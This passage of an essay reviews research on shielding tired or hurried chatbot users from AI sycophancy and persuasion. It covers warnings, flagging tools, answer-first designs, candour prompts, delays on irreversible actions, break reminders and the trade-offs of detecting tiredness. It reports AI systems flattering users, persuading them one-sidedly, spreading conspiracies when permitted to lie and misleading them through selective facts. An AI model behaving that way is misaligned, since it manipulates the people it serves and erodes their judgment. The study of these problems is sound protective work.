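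Warnings did much better against an AI instructed to change people's minds. In Orchinik and Rand's *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with such a model. Some first read that language models can be told to persuade and may present only one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48%. On a 100-point scale, the average reduction was 2.06 points, about a quarter of the average shift of 8.42, so the size of the benefit depends on how the researchers average across topics.

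The AI in these experiments argued against the participant's initial view unless that view was near the middle of the scale. People have less reason to resist a sycophantic chatbot, which may explain why a warning that works against persuasion does little against flattery.

None of these researchers compared tired or hurried people with others. Orchinik and Rand excluded 456 of their 3,916 recruits for failing attention or bot checks, and some of those people probably resembled the users who most need protection. A short warning may give a tired user a simple reason to resist, as a disclaimer did for people with low self-control in Janssen and Fennis's experiments, but users have to read the warning and remember it when the AI praises them.

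With a tool that flags individual answers, users don't have to remember to check. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that sends each exchange to a second AI model, normally from a different company, to check for 14 kinds of problem, including sycophancy. A small label under the answer shows whether the second model found anything. Users can click the label to read an explanation and see the relevant passages highlighted in the answer.

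Forty-five frequent chatbot users tried the extension for two weeks. Nearly all said they had become more aware of the risks, but the researchers found no clear change in how they used chatbots, although one reported having "stopped putting so much emotion into my responses and prompts". A hurried user can easily ignore a small label. Elangovan and colleagues also note that people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly.

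### Making users commit to an answer first

Designers can also make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call such measures cognitive forcing functions. The researchers showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI made suggestions, but it misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

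Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose an answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it or click a button to ask for it. Results did not differ significantly between these three forcing designs, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting or asking.

Together, the forcing designs reduced overreliance in identifying the ingredient from 64% to 48%. When the AI was wrong, people using these designs identified the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the suggestion immediately and 49% for people who had no AI. The designs therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost to the AI's mistakes. They did not improve overall results, which included meals where the AI was right.

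Buçinca and colleagues also compared people with high and low need for cognition. This table covers meals where the AI was wrong. The first figure in each cell is for people who saw the suggestion immediately, and the second is for people using a forcing design.

| Need for cognition | Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | Identified the right ingredient | Also chose the best replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
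| High | 77%, 57% | 8%, 29% | 2%, 11% |
| Low | 50%, 37% | 9%, 26% | 3%, 6% |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly benefits people who already enjoy thinking. If so, it might also do less for people who are temporarily unwilling to think. But the researchers tested the effect separately in people who enjoy thinking more and those who enjoy it less, and did not test whether it differed between the two groups. Both groups became much better at identifying the ingredient, with gains of 21 and 17 percentage points. The gains differed more for completely correct answers (9 and 3 points), but this difference is only about 1.5 times its standard error.

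People with a high need for cognition liked the forcing designs less than immediate suggestions, while the others showed no significant preference. The people least inclined to think may therefore not object most to these designs. But someone who tolerates a 30-second wait in a paid experiment may not tolerate it when in a hurry. Buçinca and colleagues also excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for mostly picking ingredients that weren't on the plate.

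A later experiment by Swaroop and colleagues suggests that answering before seeing the AI's advice can also help hurried people. Payment combined with feedback also led people to reject more wrong advice, but chatbot users rarely get either.

Asking users to give their own answer first could backfire with a sycophantic chatbot, because it will tend to agree with any answer it sees. Designers would have to hide the user's answer until the chatbot has given its own. For example, a café owner could enter the amount she thinks she can afford to borrow in a box the chatbot can't see, then ask it how much a café with her accounts could safely borrow. If the two figures differ, she has a reason to look again, even if she is tired.

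### Making the model less sycophantic for everyone

Making the assistant more candid should protect tired and hurried users, at least from empty praise, because they don't have to notice or resist praise that it never gives.

Even simple instructions can make a large difference. Naveed and Fain's accuracy instructions more than halved the model's wrong final answers under pressure. In a Georgia Tech simulation reported by Jason Lee, telling a chatbot not to simply agree reduced delusion-affirming answers by 73.8%.

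According to AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, models become significantly less sycophantic if they first turn the user's statement into a question. This worked better than telling them not to be sycophantic. If a user writes, "I'm right to lend my brother the money," the assistant would first rewrite this as "Should this person lend their brother the money?" Developers can build in this step, so users who are too rushed to phrase a question carefully still benefit.

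Developers can also instruct models to be accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Models could raise belief in the theory substantially when researchers allowed them to lie, but were much less effective when instructed to give only accurate information. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, a chatbot limited to true facts could still mislead people by choosing which ones to report, so developers also need to check what answers leave out.

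*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that reducing sycophancy by suppressing a user's influence can make a model less reliable if the model also stops responding to good reasons. Suppose a user points out that the assistant has misread the date on a contract. A model that treats every objection as pressure would repeat its mistake, and a hurried user might give up and accept it. Developers should therefore test both whether a model resists pressure and whether it changes its answer when given new evidence.

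Developers must also avoid mistaking courtesy for sycophancy. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), researchers had human-written answers rewritten to show more willingness to listen. Their sycophancy measures flagged almost every rewritten answer as validating or more positive, probably because the rewriting instructions said to begin by showing that the writer was listening. A company that tried only to lower such scores might make its assistant colder without making its judgements more candid.

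The commercial obstacle may be greater than the technical one. People liked Naveed and Fain's accurate version less, so a company that makes its assistant more candid could lose users to a competitor that doesn't. Georgetown Law (2025) proposes product safeguards, independent audits and public disclosure. Publishing measures of sycophancy that can be compared across products could help candid companies show users the benefits, although users might still choose the more flattering product.

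### Putting the disagreement first and delaying final steps

A candid answer protects a tired user only if the user takes in the correction. Two proposed changes might help, but researchers do not seem to have tested either on tired or hurried chatbot users.

One way to protect these users is to put any important disagreement in the first sentence. Suppose an exhausted employee asks about her resignation letter, which accuses her manager of theft. If the assistant begins, "Don't send this yet, because it accuses your manager of theft without evidence," she will see the warning even if she reads only one line. She could miss it if the assistant began by saying that her anger is understandable and the letter is well written, and mentioned the lack of evidence only in the fourth paragraph.

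Even tired readers can use a clear opening as a cue. But blunt disagreement can make people defensive, and some of them might keep reading if the opening shows that the assistant has listened. An opening may be able to do both in one sentence, as in "You have good reason to be angry, but don't send this letter yet."

The assistant should open with a strong warning only when a problem is serious and it has good reason to believe the problem is real. A hurried user may accept the first line whether it is right or wrong, so a mistaken warning could lead them to abandon a good plan. Frequent warnings about minor faults would also teach users to skip the opening.

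The other proposal is to delay steps that users can't undo. An assistant that can send emails could save the resignation letter as a draft until the morning, and one that can make purchases could leave an expensive item in the basket overnight. Such delays lower the loss *L* in the formula for expected harm even if the user has accepted all the praise, so they should work for people who are too tired to question the assistant at all.

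A delay alone may not be enough, because the user may remember only the praise. The assistant could show its main objection again beside the draft, so the user sees it when rested.

Delays are less useful for people with deadlines. For a job applicant with ten minutes left to submit a form, waiting until morning would do more harm than a badly worded answer. Users would need a quick way to override the delay, although some would override it when they shouldn't.

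### Responding to signs of a risky state

Developers could reserve delays and forced checks for users who seem tired or hurried. Some companies already do something similar by showing break reminders after long sessions. OpenAI introduced them in ChatGPT in August 2025.

California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to show a reminder at least every three hours of continuous use to users they know are minors. The reminder must say that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break. New York's companion law requires operators to tell users of any age that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours in a long one. It does not require a suggestion to take a break.

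There seems to be no published evidence on whether break reminders reduce the influence of sycophancy. The "AI, not human" banner failed, so there is little reason to expect much from New York's notice, although a notice that interrupts a three-hour conversation may have more effect than a banner people see from the start. California's reminder to take a break is more promising, particularly for people who slowly become convinced of something over a long conversation, because a break could give them time to rest or talk to someone else. But the reminder would never reach someone who asks a single question late at night and acts on the answer within minutes.

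Developers can have a model respond when a user seems tired, rushed or unmotivated, or they can make it more candid with everyone. The better choice depends partly on how much of the total harm occurs in sessions where users are not checking closely. Suppose these make up 20% of sessions and each does twice the harm of an ordinary session. If an ordinary session does 1 unit of harm, 100 sessions do 80 × 1 + 20 × 2 = 120 units. The sessions without close checking account for 40 of those units, or a third.

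A system that finds 60% of these sessions and halves the harm in them removes

1/3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.10

or 10% of all the harm. Reducing harm by a tenth in every session would achieve the same. In general, if low-scrutiny sessions are a share *f* of the total and each carries *r* times the usual harm, the share of harm removed is

*f* × *r* / (1 − *f* + *f* × *r*) × *D* × *C*

where *D* is the share of these sessions that the system finds and *C* is the reduction in harm when it finds one. The table keeps *f* at 20%, *D* at 60% and *C* at 50%.

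| Harm per low-scrutiny session, compared with others | Share of all harm in these sessions | Harm removed by the system |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 20% | 6% |
| Twice as much | 33% | 10% |
| Three times as much | 43% | 13% |
| Five times as much | 56% | 17% |

Even if all the harm occurred in low-scrutiny sessions, this system would remove only 30% of it. A change that makes every answer more candid also reaches the sessions that the system misses, and its value doesn't depend on the disputed claim that sycophancy does more harm to tired users. Developers can use both strategies, but these figures suggest starting with the general one, especially since simple instructions have cut some measures of sycophancy by far more than a tenth.

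The calculation for the detection system also leaves out false alarms. Suppose the system wrongly flags 10% of ordinary sessions. Out of 1,000 sessions, it would correctly flag 120 of the 200 low-scrutiny ones and wrongly flag 80 of the other 800, so two in five of its alarms would be false. If only 50 of the 1,000 sessions were low-scrutiny, it would correctly flag 30 and wrongly flag 95, so about three in four of its alarms would be false.

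If the assistant responds to signs of tiredness only by being more candid, mistaking an alert user for a tired one does little harm. But if candour does no harm to alert users, the assistant can be candid with everyone without detecting who is tired. Detection is worth considering only for measures that would annoy most people, such as delays, and mistakes do the most harm with those measures.

Detecting tiredness also raises privacy concerns. To guess that someone is tired, a company might analyse their typing errors, the hours they keep and changes in how they write. These signs are unreliable, and collecting them could create new risks, such as a company using its knowledge of when people are least careful to sell them things. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) asks companies what interaction data they collect, whether they share or sell it, and how they identify high-risk users.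 Companies should answer these questions before they try to detect tiredness.

Checking the answer for sycophancy is less intrusive than estimating how tired the user is. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) argues for identifying harmful sycophancy as it occurs, because users are unlikely to notice it. Willison's *Quoting Anthropic* (2026) describes a classifier that checks whether Claude is willing to push back, keeps its position when challenged and praises ideas in proportion to their merit. A similar system could review an answer before the user sees it. It would still have to process the conversation, and an outside tool such as Safety Nudges sends that conversation to another company.

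The assistant could also ask users to confirm high-stakes requests, such as sending a resignation letter or transferring savings, whatever the time of day. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially, taking into account how uncertain the AI is and how inclined the user is to think. An extra check is easier to justify when it is triggered by the stakes or the AI's uncertainty than by a guess about the user's mental state.

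Some people will find such protections paternalistic. An adult may want encouragement after a hard day, and being told that you seem too tired to make a decision is insulting. Candour is easier to defend against this objection than delay, because it informs users and leaves the choice to them. The assistant can still reply warmly to someone who asks only for encouragement, as long as it doesn't claim a bad plan is good.

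Users could choose stronger protection in advance. Someone who regrets sending late-night emails might set the assistant to hold them until eight in the morning. The company wouldn't need to guess when that person was tired, and the user would have chosen the delay. This proposal is also untested, and it wouldn't protect people who don't realise they are at risk.

Busy users will also switch off protections that slow them down. Safety Nudges has a pause button, and Buçinca and colleagues expect people to resist systems that use forcing. If users turned off the detection system in half of the low-scrutiny sessions it would have caught, the system would remove 5% of the harm instead of 10%. The loss would be greater if the most hurried users, who may be the most vulnerable, were the most likely to turn it off.
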